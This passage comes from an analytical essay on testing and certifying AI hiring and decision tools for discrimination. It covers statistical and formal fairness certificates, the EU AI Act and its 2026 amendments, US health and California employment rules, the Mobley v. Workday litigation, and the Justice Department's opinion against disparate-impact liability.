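A 1% failure rate can still matter a great deal. Among 2,000 applicants it affects 20 people, who might be the 20 whose CVs mention a mosque's youth club. An overall certificate wouldn't reveal this. The tester could issue a separate certificate for each kind of CV, but would then have to allow for the number of certificates. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) notes that, for a related method, guarantees that hold for each group separately don't hold for all of them together at the same confidence. With six independent certificates at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 26%. The usual correction divides the permitted error by six, so each certificate needs 546 passes instead of 368 to reach 0.99, or 3,276 across all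 six.

Sampling also works poorly for very rare failures. Nazeri and colleagues studied the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. In one experiment, sampling with a limit of about 1,000 output tokens found no harmful replies and gave an interval from 0 to 0.26 for that probability. Their own method searches the tree of possible replies for harmful ones and adds up their exact probabilities under the model. In the same experiment, it gave a lower bound of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at one common setting. This bound holds without a confidence level because the method counts only replies the model can give.

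A similar search could prove that a hiring model sometimes gives biased replies. It couldn't prove that such replies are rare, since it might have missed many others. The search also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which outside auditors of commercial models seldom have.

### Errors in the detector

When a model writes text instead of giving a score, a person or a program has to judge whether the text is biased. Chaudhary and colleagues compared their BOLD detector with three human annotators on 490 pairs of completions, and it matched the majority judgment in 76% of cases. When it flagged bias, the annotators agreed 93% of the time, but it found only half of the pairs they considered biased. A detector that misses half the biased replies and raises no false alarms would report a true rate of 14% as 7%. The researchers accept that their bounds on the rate of unbiased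 replies are therefore probably too high. They also think some of the apparent false alarms were really biased, which would mean that part of the disagreement is about what counts as bias.

A larger sample doesn't help with this problem. If the detector never recognises a polite but dismissive summary of a woman's career as biased, a million tests will produce a very narrow confidence interval around the wrong number.

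Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, offer a partial remedy. People label a small set of replies, and the tester uses these labels to estimate how often the detector catches real failures (its true positive rate, TPR) and how often it flags good replies (its false positive rate, FPR). If the highest acceptable failure rate is a, a model exactly at that limit should have a flagged rate of

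a′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a

Suppose the detector catches 50% of biased replies and wrongly flags 3% of fair ones, roughly what LLMCert-B's figures imply. If the limit on biased replies is 10%, a′ is 0.03 + 0.47 × 0.10, or 7.7%. To pass, the model's share of flagged replies must be below 7.7% by a margin that allows for chance, including chance in the estimates of TPR and FPR. With 10,000 replies checked by the detector, and human labels for 50 biased and 450 fair ones, Feng and colleagues' formula gives a pass mark of about 6.0%. More than nine-tenths of the uncertainty comes from the 500 human labels, so running the detector on another 100,000 replies would barely change the pass mark.

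The correction works only if the detector makes the same kinds of errors on the large set as on the small one. It also assumes that the human labels are correct. That is a serious assumption for a charge of discrimination, because annotators who rate the tone of a sentence aren't deciding whether an employer has broken the law.

### Proving a property for every input in a region

Deterministic verification involves no sampling, so its guarantees are not subject to sampling error. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Chen and colleagues trained embeddings in which gendered words such as "male" and "female" lie very close together. They then let every number in the embedding of each word in a sentence vary by up to ε in either direction, which defines a small box around the word. If the box around a gendered word contains the other gendered words,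 anything the verifier proves about the whole box is true of all of them.

The verifier then passes the box through the network one operation at a time, calculating at each step a shape that is certain to contain every possible result. Chen and colleagues used zonotopes, symmetrical shapes that a computer can store as a centre and a list of directions. If the final shape lies entirely on one side of the decision boundary, no point in the original box can change the model's prediction. The verifier repeats this to find the largest ε for which the proof succeeds, and certifies the sentence if that ε is at least the greatest distance between the related words.

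The task was to predict, from 1994 US census records rewritten as sentences, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. A model with eight transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up a language model, got a certificate for 45 of 50 sentences. A ten-block model got one for six of 50, though both models were 88% accurate.

The drop from 90% to 12% doesn't show that the larger model was more biased. The verifier can follow some operations exactly, but for others it has to use a shape somewhat larger than the true set of results, and the excess builds up from block to block. Suppose the model predicts a high income when its output is above 50, and the output stays between 61 and 63 however the gendered words are changed. After eight blocks, the calculated range might be 55 to 69, which proves that the prediction can't change. After ten blocks, it might be 44 to 80, and the proof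 fails even though the true output never falls below 61. The proof can also fail because of the many points in the box that don't correspond to any word.

This kind of verification is sound but incomplete, meaning that a certificate always holds but a fair model may fail to get one. Chen and colleagues say the ten-block model might be harder to verify or really unfair. They count a sentence as fair only if they can prove it. That rule is sensible for awarding certificates, but a regulator shouldn't use it to infer discrimination, because it would penalise employers for the size of their models. To show bias, a tester has to produce a pair of sentences that get different predictions.

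Size is the main obstacle to using these proofs. Chen and colleagues left out BERT, a 2018 language model whose smaller version has 12 blocks, because it was too large to verify. The models that employers now use to read CVs are far larger. The method also requires full access to the model and embeddings trained for the purpose from lists of gendered words, which someone has to choose and update, so an employer couldn't use it to verify a commercial chatbot. For now, requiring deterministic proof would in effect ban the use of large language models for such decisions.

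### Guarantees built into the output

Another line of research changes how the model produces its answers so that they come with a guarantee. Much of it uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of plausible answers large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The method uses past cases with known answers to set the size. The guarantee holds when new cases are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the order of the combined cases carries no information.

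*COFT* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) applies this to each token as a model writes. It makes a copy of the prompt that replaces words revealing race, sex or religion with neutral markers. The model predicts the next token from the original and from the masked copy, and COFT blends the two predictions to weaken the influence of those words. It then allows only tokens that are likely enough in both the blend and the prediction from the masked copy. If no token qualifies, it picks the most likely one from the blend.

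On a hiring data set, the gap in selection rates between groups fell from 18.4 to 11.8 percentage points for one model, Llama 2 13B. The model's score on a set of mathematics problems hardly changed (47.9% before and 47.5% after), but it generated text about 10% more slowly.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results might suggest. It is only that the set of allowed tokens will contain the correct next token, as defined by the calibration text, at least 90% of the time. A filter that allowed every token would meet this condition and do nothing about bias. The guarantee also applies to only one step at a time. Over a 100-token answer, the simplest way to keep the total risk of excluding a correct token at 10% is to allow a risk of only 0.1% at each step, which means letting in many more tokens. Fayyazi and colleagues say that their main theorem doesn't cover a whole chain of reasoning,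 and that the method can't find every implicit clue to a person's identity. The gap of 11.8 points that remains with the filter on could also be enough for adverse impact. If one group's selection rate were 50%, the other's would be 38.2%, an impact ratio of 0.76.

Equal guarantees for each group may not lead to equal treatment. Suppose a model gives a recruiter a set of possible grades for each applicant, and the set contains the right grade 90% of the time for both men and women. If the men's sets usually contain one grade and the women's contain three, the recruiter learns much less about the women. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that fairer decisions were associated with equal set sizes, not with equal coverage (how often the sets contain the right answer). The study used a language model in place of human decision-makers, so it is uncertain how far this applies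 to real recruiters.

Models that grade text are the closest research equivalent of a CV scorer. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) presents a method for limiting how far these models' scores can move when something irrelevant changes. The method measures how sensitive the scores are to such changes, pulls all the scores towards a central value, and adds random noise. The change in scores then stays below a tolerance τ with probability at least 1 − δ. The adjusted rankings had a correlation of between 61% and 99% with the originals. Feuer and colleagues tested changes in formatting and in how the model weighed its grading criteria, not changes in race or sex, and the guarantee covers only the batch of texts and the kinds of change they measured.

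A guarantee that limits how much a score changes can also be met without making decisions fairer. The proof holds however little noise is added, so the bound depends on the scores being insensitive to begin with or on moving them closer together. Suppose a CV scores 74 with a man's name and 66 with a woman's, and the cut-off is 70. If the employer divides every score's distance from 50 by ten, the two scores become 52.4 and 51.6, and the equivalent cut-off is 52. The name now changes the score by only 0.8 points, which would satisfy a two-point tolerance, but the man still gets the interview and the woman doesn't. A useful specification for hiring should therefore limit changes in decisions or rankings, not in raw scores.

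### What a specification leaves out

Whoever writes the specification has a lot of control over the result. A provider could leave out the names its model treats worst, or draw CVs only from occupations where it performs well, and still get a mathematically correct certificate. The inputs need to resemble what the employer's model will receive, and someone other than the provider should check that they do.

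The law doesn't supply a ready-made specification. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025) notes that legal knowledge about fairness is often implicit and scattered across many documents. A developer told not to discriminate by sex still has to decide which words reveal sex, which uses of them are legitimate, and what counts as a different outcome. Proxies are especially hard to list. A certificate for name swaps doesn't cover references to a women's college, career breaks or writing style unless the specification includes them. Changing a career break may also change something the employer is entitled to consider.

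Even a deterministic proof that swapping names never changes a model's recommendations would not limit its selection rates. Suppose a model ignores names and recommends every applicant without a career break, and 800 of 1,000 male applicants and 500 of 1,000 female applicants have had no break. The model would pass every name-swap test, however much computing power was used, but its selection rates would be 80% for men and 50% for women, an impact ratio of 0.63.

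A tester could write a statistical certificate for selection rates instead. This would require a random sample of real applicants whose race and sex are known, usually a larger sample than name swaps need. Such data can be hard to get in Europe because data protection law often forbids companies to collect it, as *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* notes. Name swaps avoid this problem because the tester can invent the names and doesn't need to know anyone's race.

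Even a certificate for selection rates would cover only one idea of fairness. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) draws on well-known mathematical results showing that fairness measures can conflict. Suppose a risk score means the same thing for two groups, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 in each group default on their loans. If the groups have different overall default rates, their average scores generally can't match both among people who repay and among people who default. The paper concludes that satisfying one measure isn't enough to certify a system as fair without qualification, and that regulators should require reasons for the measure chosen. A certificate can prove that a lender meets its chosen standard, but the choice still needs a legal or moral argument.

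### Whether regulators accept certificates

No regulator appears to accept a mathematical certificate as sufficient proof that a language model doesn't discriminate. New York's law requires impact ratios and either selection rates or scoring rates, so an employer couldn't submit a certificate covering name swaps in place of those figures. The employer could still offer one as evidence in a dispute.

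Regulators and standards bodies are more familiar with another kind of certification, in which an independent body attests that a product or organisation meets a standard. Freiberger and Buchmann (2024), in *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, tried to work out what such a standard should contain. They interviewed 14 experts, 12 from industry and two from academia, and arrived at six groups of criteria with 18 subdivisions: the certification process, governance, data, project planning, modelling and evaluation, and operations. Some experts worried that certification would put small companies at a disadvantage, and some wanted to certify individuals instead of processes. Freiberger and Buchmann found no common auditing standards at the time, and thought checking outputs against mathematical definitions wouldn't necessarily produce a fair system.

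Progress since then has been slow. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) reported that internationally recognised schemes for certifying AI fairness were still limited. India had a fairness standard and was discussing voluntary certification based on it, but the work was at an early stage.

*Bounding the Black Box* argues that EU conformity assessment bodies should be able to check statistical certificates, and criticizes the current use of documents about a company's processes in place of measurements. The paper acknowledges that a certificate is only as meaningful as its threshold, which engineers can't set by themselves. A regulator would have to decide whether to tolerate one changed decision in a hundred or one in a thousand, and for which names, jobs and prompts. The regulator would also need to know that the employer is running the model that passed, which cryptographic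 proofs may eventually help to show.

Supporters of formal guarantees are right that a regulator should ask for a defined set of inputs, a random sample and a stated margin of error. For models that score or rank applicants, testers can already provide all three with a few hundred name swaps, so there is little excuse for leaving them out of a matched-pair audit. The case for making a certificate the main legal test is much weaker, because deterministic proofs don't work at the necessary scale and the certificates that do work don't address selection rates.

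## The case for assessing the whole system and its management

Audits and certificates both produce measurements, and supporters of the third position think no single measurement can settle whether a system is fair. A model can pass every name-swap test and still select far fewer women than men, and some fairness measures conflict with each other. Supporters conclude that the law should require an organisation to record how it looked for risks, what it tested, what it changed as a result and how it would notice if a problem came back. Test results would be only part of this record, and the law would not set a pass mark on a single metric.

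Suppose a company sells a CV-scoring tool. In a trial, its staff find an impact ratio of 0.63 for women and trace the gap to career breaks. When they make the model ignore breaks, the ratio rises to 0.88 and the scores predict job performance as well as before. They record the remaining gap, tell customers which kinds of job they haven't tested, and check the ratio every quarter. A rival's tool also has a ratio of 0.88, but nobody there has investigated the cause of the gap or plans to test again. A single audit of selection rates would give both tools the same result.

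The first company's record would also help a court with the later steps of a disparate-impact claim, because it contains evidence on whether the scores predict good work and whether a less harmful version was available.

The EU AI Act is the most developed law of this kind, and Colorado's legislature took a similar approach in its 2024 AI Act.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Most of those that make decisions about people qualify because of how they are used. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight areas of high-risk use, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The entry on essential services, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, covers credit scoring (except to detect fraud), the pricing of life and health insurance (but not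 car or home insurance), and decisions by or for public authorities on who qualifies for benefits or health care.

In health care, small differences in use can decide whether a system is high-risk. For example, the European Commission considers a system high-risk if it evaluates who is eligible for preventive screening. A system that only identifies people who may need preventive care falls outside that category, as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. AI in a medical device can be high-risk under a separate rule if it serves a safety function and the device already needs an outside assessment.

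Intended purpose matters, so a general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk merely because someone could ask it to rank CVs. An employer that turns one into a screening tool can become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, the chatbot's original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers may not change its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer with a provider's duties and very little of the information needed to meet them.

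A provider may also decide that a system in one of the eight areas poses no significant risk and is exempt. The provider must document that decision before selling the system and register it in an EU database, and national authorities can ask for the reasoning. Unlike New York's Local Law 144, this rule would make at least some claims of exemption visible, though not those of a provider that thinks its product falls outside the eight areas.

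### What a provider has to examine

The European Commission's *Article 10* sets out the Act's requirements for data. A provider must examine the data sets it uses to train, validate and test a system for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases it finds, and identify gaps in the data. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system, and suit the place and setting in which they will use it. For example, a provider that trained its CV scorer on applications to American software firms would need more representative data before selling it to Polish hospitals.

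Article 10 does not specify a metric or a pass mark. A provider could use impact ratios, name swaps or both, and would have to defend its choice if an authority asked. The article also fits older models better than language models, because a company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model may never see the text that model was trained on. The amended Act, published on EUR-Lex, requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

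The provider must also show that the system is accurate and robust. VDE, a German technical association that offers testing and certification, says the assessment covers performance and security throughout the system's life. A system can have high overall accuracy and still be much less accurate for one group. Suppose one applicant in ten has a foreign qualification. A CV scorer that correctly scores 92% of applicants with local qualifications but only 70% of those with foreign ones is still about 90% accurate overall.

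The provider's duties continue after the sale. According to the law firm CMS's summary of Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and keep evaluating whether it complies. The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination by a hiring tool could therefore be reportable, just as an injury caused by a machine could be.

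Public bodies that deploy AI, and companies that use it for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, must themselves assess its effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. Private employers generally don't have to.

### Who decides that a system conforms

The Act has two main routes to conformity. Under internal control, the provider checks its own management system and technical documents against the requirements and declares that the AI system conforms. The other route involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. *Article 43* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the amended rules on which route applies.

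| Use | Who assesses conformity | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and managing workers | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Pricing life and health insurance | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Eligibility for public benefits and health care | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
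| AI safety components in medical devices | Whoever medical device law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A CV scorer can therefore go on sale without an outside body assessing it, whereas New York requires an independent audit before use. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring, credit and the other listed uses. According to the text of Article 43 on activeMind.legal, it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

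National authorities can inspect a provider's documents after the sale, and bodies that enforce equality law can request them through those authorities, but a rejected applicant has no right to do either. EU providers also don't have to publish their test results, so outsiders can't check them as they can in New York.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Replacing the language model inside a hiring tool could easily count. But a provider that described such updates in its first assessment could argue that it had foreseen them, so the authority would need to check whether the original tests actually covered the new model.

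### What a harmonised standard would add

The AI Act's requirements are general, and the EU relies on technical standards to explain how to meet them. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write these at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, the standard is "harmonised", and a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. An authority can still find that the system doesn't comply, but it has to overcome the presumption. The presumption applies only to the AI Act, so a rejected applicant could still sue under discrimination law.

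A standard is convenient for providers of hiring tools, but they may assess themselves whether or not one exists. A provider of a biometric system must go to a notified body if it hasn't fully applied the standards.

The most important standard here, prEN 18283 on managing bias, is still a draft. *Artificial Intelligence*, its entry in the German standards body DIN's catalogue, dates the start of the work to November 2024 and the English draft to November 2026. National standards bodies have to comment and vote on the draft before it becomes a European standard, and the Official Journal reference comes after that, so no provider can yet rely on it for a presumption of conformity.

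StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* describes a draft standard for assessing and treating bias. The draft covers bias in the data used to build or assess a system, bias from design choices such as the algorithm, and bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". That phrase could cause the same difficulty as the specification of a fairness certificate, because a company that decides which biases are unwanted has some control over the result.

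A companion draft on risk management leaves companies with a similar choice. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* says the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify a level. A provider could set its lowest acceptable impact ratio at 0.70, measure 0.72, and record that the risk was within its limit. An authority could object that 0.70 was too low, but the standard wouldn't supply a better figure.

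Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes a third draft standard, on quality management, which went out for public comment in October 2025. It is meant to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the Act's rule on how providers organise their compliance. Even a company that followed the standard perfectly would have only a presumption that its management system was in order.

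*Standardised bias?*, an article on the European standards bodies, doubts that the law can rely this heavily on standards, on grounds of feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights. The legitimacy objection seems strongest on the question of how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Engineers can standardise how to calculate an impact ratio, but whether 0.72 is tolerable in hiring is a legal and political question. The drafts leave that decision to the provider, who has the most to gain from a lenient threshold.

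### What the 2026 amendments changed

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for hiring, credit and the other listed uses. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators delayed the duties because the standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules weren't ready.

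A further concession exempts systems already on the market from conformity assessment until their design changes significantly. For example, a provider that lawfully sells the first copy of a CV scorer in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without an assessment. Language-model products change often, so the exemption may not last long for most of them, but it gives providers a reason to describe each change as minor.

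The Omnibus also settled when a company may use sensitive personal data to look for bias. EU data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and some other traits, which can make discrimination harder to find. Sex and age aren't among these traits, so a company can test for gaps between men and women under the ordinary rules.

The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use this data for bias detection in exceptional cases. The new Article 4a extends the permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. The Commission had wanted to let companies use the data where "necessary", but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that legislators restored the stricter test of "strict necessity". The EU's data protection authorities had asked for this in January 2026, according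 to the National Law Review.

A company that relies on Article 4a must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must limit reuse of the data it does use, secure it, control who sees it, and keep it from other parties. The company must also record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

Under these conditions, a company would struggle to justify collecting real applicants' ethnicity for name-swap tests, which work with invented CVs. It would have a much stronger case that collecting this data is strictly necessary for an audit of selection rates, which needs real applicants.

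Two of the conditions may hinder good auditing. If nobody outside the company is allowed to access the data, an independent auditor may struggle to check the calculations, unless the auditor works on the company's premises or counts as acting for the company. The text contains no rule on how to treat auditors. A company that has deleted the data after correcting a bias also can't rerun the old test a year later to see whether the correction lasted. It would have to collect new data and justify doing so again.

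Article 4a permits deployers to test but does not require it, so an employer that buys a CV scorer can choose whether to check its own selection rates by ethnicity.

### A duty of reasonable efforts in US health care

US health regulators have adopted a much shorter version of the same idea. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 rule, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that these tools include paper flowcharts for sorting emergency patients as well as software.

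Federal regulations, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, give a hospital a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use variables measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each one it finds, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule doesn't require the hospital to run a particular test, hire an auditor or publish anything.

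The duty to search covers only tools that use the listed variables. A tool that ranks patients by their past medical spending may use none of them, but it could still disadvantage a group that has had less access to care. A language model that reads doctors' notes may have no separate variable for race even though the notes mention it. The general ban on discrimination still applies to both tools, but a hospital might reasonably think it had no duty to search for them.

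The requirements for patient care decision support tools took effect on 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, and the section containing them was still in force in February 2026. In October 2025 a federal court struck down other parts of the 2024 rule, which had extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The health department announced in June 2026 that it wouldn't enforce those parts, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*. Because the ruling concerned gender identity, the duty on decision tools appears to stand.

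### How testing counts in a dispute

The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) announced employment rules that apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated decisions. The rules took effect on 1 October 2025 and do not require anyone to keep testing for bias. Fox Rothschild's *Employment discrimination using AI is still discrimination* (2025) nevertheless advises employers that a bias audit can help them, because evidence of anti-bias testing, or the absence of such evidence, is relevant to a discrimination claim or to the defence against it.

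The court can consider the quality, scope and date of the testing, its results and the employer's response. An employer that tested the tool on its own applicants last month and corrected a gap would have a useful defence, while relying on a three-year-old report from the vendor would be a weak one. An employer that measured an impact ratio of 0.6 and kept using the tool unchanged might be worse off than if it had never tested. This is close to what supporters of the third position want, since the employer gets credit for good management but no immunity for a passing score.

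Employers must also keep records, including data from automated decisions, for at least four years, as Akin's *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) notes. These records let a claimant's expert calculate selection rates even if the employer never did. Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025) reported that the council left the state legislature to decide how much liability AI developers should bear.

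A federal court in California is considering part of that question in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley and other rejected applicants are suing Workday, which sells hiring software to employers. They allege that its screening tools reject Black, disabled and over-40 applicants at higher rates. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, assesses how well an applicant's skills fit a job.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she thought common evidence could show whether the system had a disparate impact on people over 40, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the system's recommendations. HR Dive reported that in March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact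 claims. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that on 6 July she refused to let Workday appeal on that point before the case ended.

Her ruling of 22 June 2026 also allowed claims under California law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law Workday could be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is liable. The judge let one plaintiff argue that the software treats signs such as medical leave as proxies for disability. None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminate.

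The applicants have had trouble getting the evidence that would answer that. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests secret under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she relied on the facts that Workday's lawyers had chosen the data, the purpose was legal advice and not business, and Workday hadn't given the data to a regulator. She also held that Workday hadn't waived the privilege by stating outside the lawsuit, in an "AI Fact Sheet", that it tests for bias.

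A company can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias without telling claimants what it found. If it used the results as a defence in court, it would probably have to disclose them. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put bias testing under the direction of lawyers, which is sensible for a defendant but works against the aims of the third position. Workday gave access to its tests only to people who needed them for legal advice, according to the law firm Houston Harbaugh. If a company applies such a limit strictly, engineers who could correct a bias may never see the test that revealed it.

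A legal duty to test would change this. Under Judge Beeler's reasoning, a test that a company ran for a regulator's file would be much harder to withhold from claimants. This is a good argument for making the record compulsory.

The applicants also asked for data on people who had applied to Workday's customers. Judge Beeler refused because Workday had no legal right to obtain that data on demand, but some customers had told the applicants to ask Workday. Workday had said that it held no data on group membership for the records used to evaluate its models for bias, according to an earlier order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The applicants did win access to reports on Workday's own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools in its hiring. CDF Labor Law (2026) adds that the order recognised even imperfect statistics as having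 "at least some probative value".

### Paperwork and monitoring

Critics of the third position object that companies can meet duties about process by producing documents. A provider could write 80 pages on how it manages bias, run one weak test and file the result. *Bounding the Black Box* makes this objection to European conformity assessment, and the rules for hiring tools partly support it. The provider assesses its own product, the draft risk standard lets it decide what risk is acceptable, and the public can't read the file. New York's law at least requires the employers it covers to publish their figures.

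Supporters reply that monitoring can find problems that no single test would. Suppose a tool passes a test in January on applicants for sales jobs, selecting 50% of men and 48% of women. In April the employer starts using it for warehouse jobs, where it selects 40% of men and 26% of women, a ratio of 0.65. The January result was correct, but the test didn't cover warehouse applicants. Under an annual audit, the employer could use the tool for warehouse jobs for nine months before the next test, whereas a quarterly check of each job would find the gap by the summer.

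Monitoring also helps when samples are small. If an employer selects 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women in one month, the gap could easily be chance, but if the same result occurs in each of five months, the combined gap is statistically significant.

These benefits depend on fixing a plan in advance. If a company tests each month separately at the usual cut-off, a perfectly fair tool has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Staff who see false alarms regularly may start to ignore them. The company also has to monitor each job separately, because pooled figures can hide gaps, as they did at pymetrics.

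Monitoring also requires data, and the Workday case is discouraging on this point. A provider that can't obtain its customers' applicant records can't monitor their selection rates, so its contracts with them must give it access. In Europe, the limits on sensitive data make monitoring by ethnicity even harder, because the provider may have to delete the data it would use for the next comparison.

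Monitoring could therefore do what the reply to the paperwork objection claims, but the EU's rules don't yet ensure that companies will do it well. A useful monitoring plan would name the groups and jobs the provider will check, the size of gap that requires action and the person who must act. The original Act gave the Commission the power to impose a common template for these plans. The Omnibus removed that power, and the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring tools begin.

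## The case against requiring tests of unequal outcomes

Supporters of audits and of management duties agree that a company should have to find out whether its system selects one group less often than another. Opponents of outcome testing disagree. They think equal treatment often produces unequal results for reasons unrelated to the employer, and that requiring employers to measure those results pushes them into illegal discrimination.

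*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) makes this case most fully. It is the Justice Department opinion of 9 June that called the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional. The Office, which advises the rest of the US government on what the law means, wrote it at the request of the EEOC's chair.

### The pressure to balance results

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and applicants need a score of at least 70 from a CV scorer to get an interview. 200 men and 150 women reach that score, so the impact ratio is 0.75. The employer could look for the cause of the gap, but it would be quicker to interview ten women who scored 69. That would raise the ratio to 0.80, but every man who scored 69 would be denied an interview because he is a man.

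The Office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, used an exam to decide whom to promote, and white firefighters did better than the others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Court held that this was unlawful, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would lose such a claim. The Office concludes that the threat of a claim was enough to make a city discriminate. Defenders of disparate impact can cite the same case as proof that the law already stops employers from balancing results by race.

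The Office also objects to measuring outcomes by group. The Guidelines require an employer to validate a selection procedure only if it has adverse impact, but the employer often can't know that until it has counted the results by group. The Office thinks this brings race into the evaluation of nearly every employment practice. The same objection would apply to New York's audit law, even though it has no pass mark. New York provides little evidence on whether audits lead employers to balance their selections, since most of the employers that researchers checked had published no audit.

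The Office would still allow disparate-impact claims as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, but under much stricter conditions. If the scorer marks down career breaks, the employer would need to show only that preferring unbroken experience is a reasonable way to pursue a valid aim. A rejected woman would have to prove that this practice caused the gap and identify another method that has less impact, works just as well and costs no more. Few applicants could do that without the vendor's test results.

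The Office's opinion treats an employer's refusal to adopt an equally good, less harmful method as possible evidence of discrimination. But it also says that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that discovers a fairer scorer could therefore be accused of discrimination for rejecting it, or for adopting it for that purpose. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion could complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing.

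These arguments don't apply to matched-pair tests, which check whether a different name changes the score and don't involve counting results by group. Someone who thinks the law should forbid only unequal treatment has good reason to want such tests.

### Objections to cost and vagueness

Other critics object to the cost or wording of testing duties without attacking disparate impact itself. Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, signed the state's 2024 AI Act with "reservations" about its effects on innovation and competition, according to Kiowa County Press' *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*. Lisa Frizell, the minority leader in the state senate, said it "would have a chilling effect on attracting tech businesses", according to CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*.

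These critics could accept some kinds of testing, but a legislature that wants a compromise needs to know which objection it is answering. An exemption for small firms or a cheap standard test would address objections about cost, and a stated metric and threshold would address objections about vagueness. None of these measures would satisfy the Office of Legal Counsel, which would probably see a numerical threshold as a step towards a quota.

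Cost is a stronger objection to outcome tests than to name swaps. An employer with 30 applicants a year would have to collect data on their race and sex, and the sample would be too small to prove much. Several hundred name swaps cost little more than running the model.

### What Colorado's 2024 Act required

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing, insurance, health care and other important services. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the US privacy group EPIC, lists the other main duties: deployers had to set up risk-management programmes and assess their systems' impact, and companies had to report to the state's attorney general.

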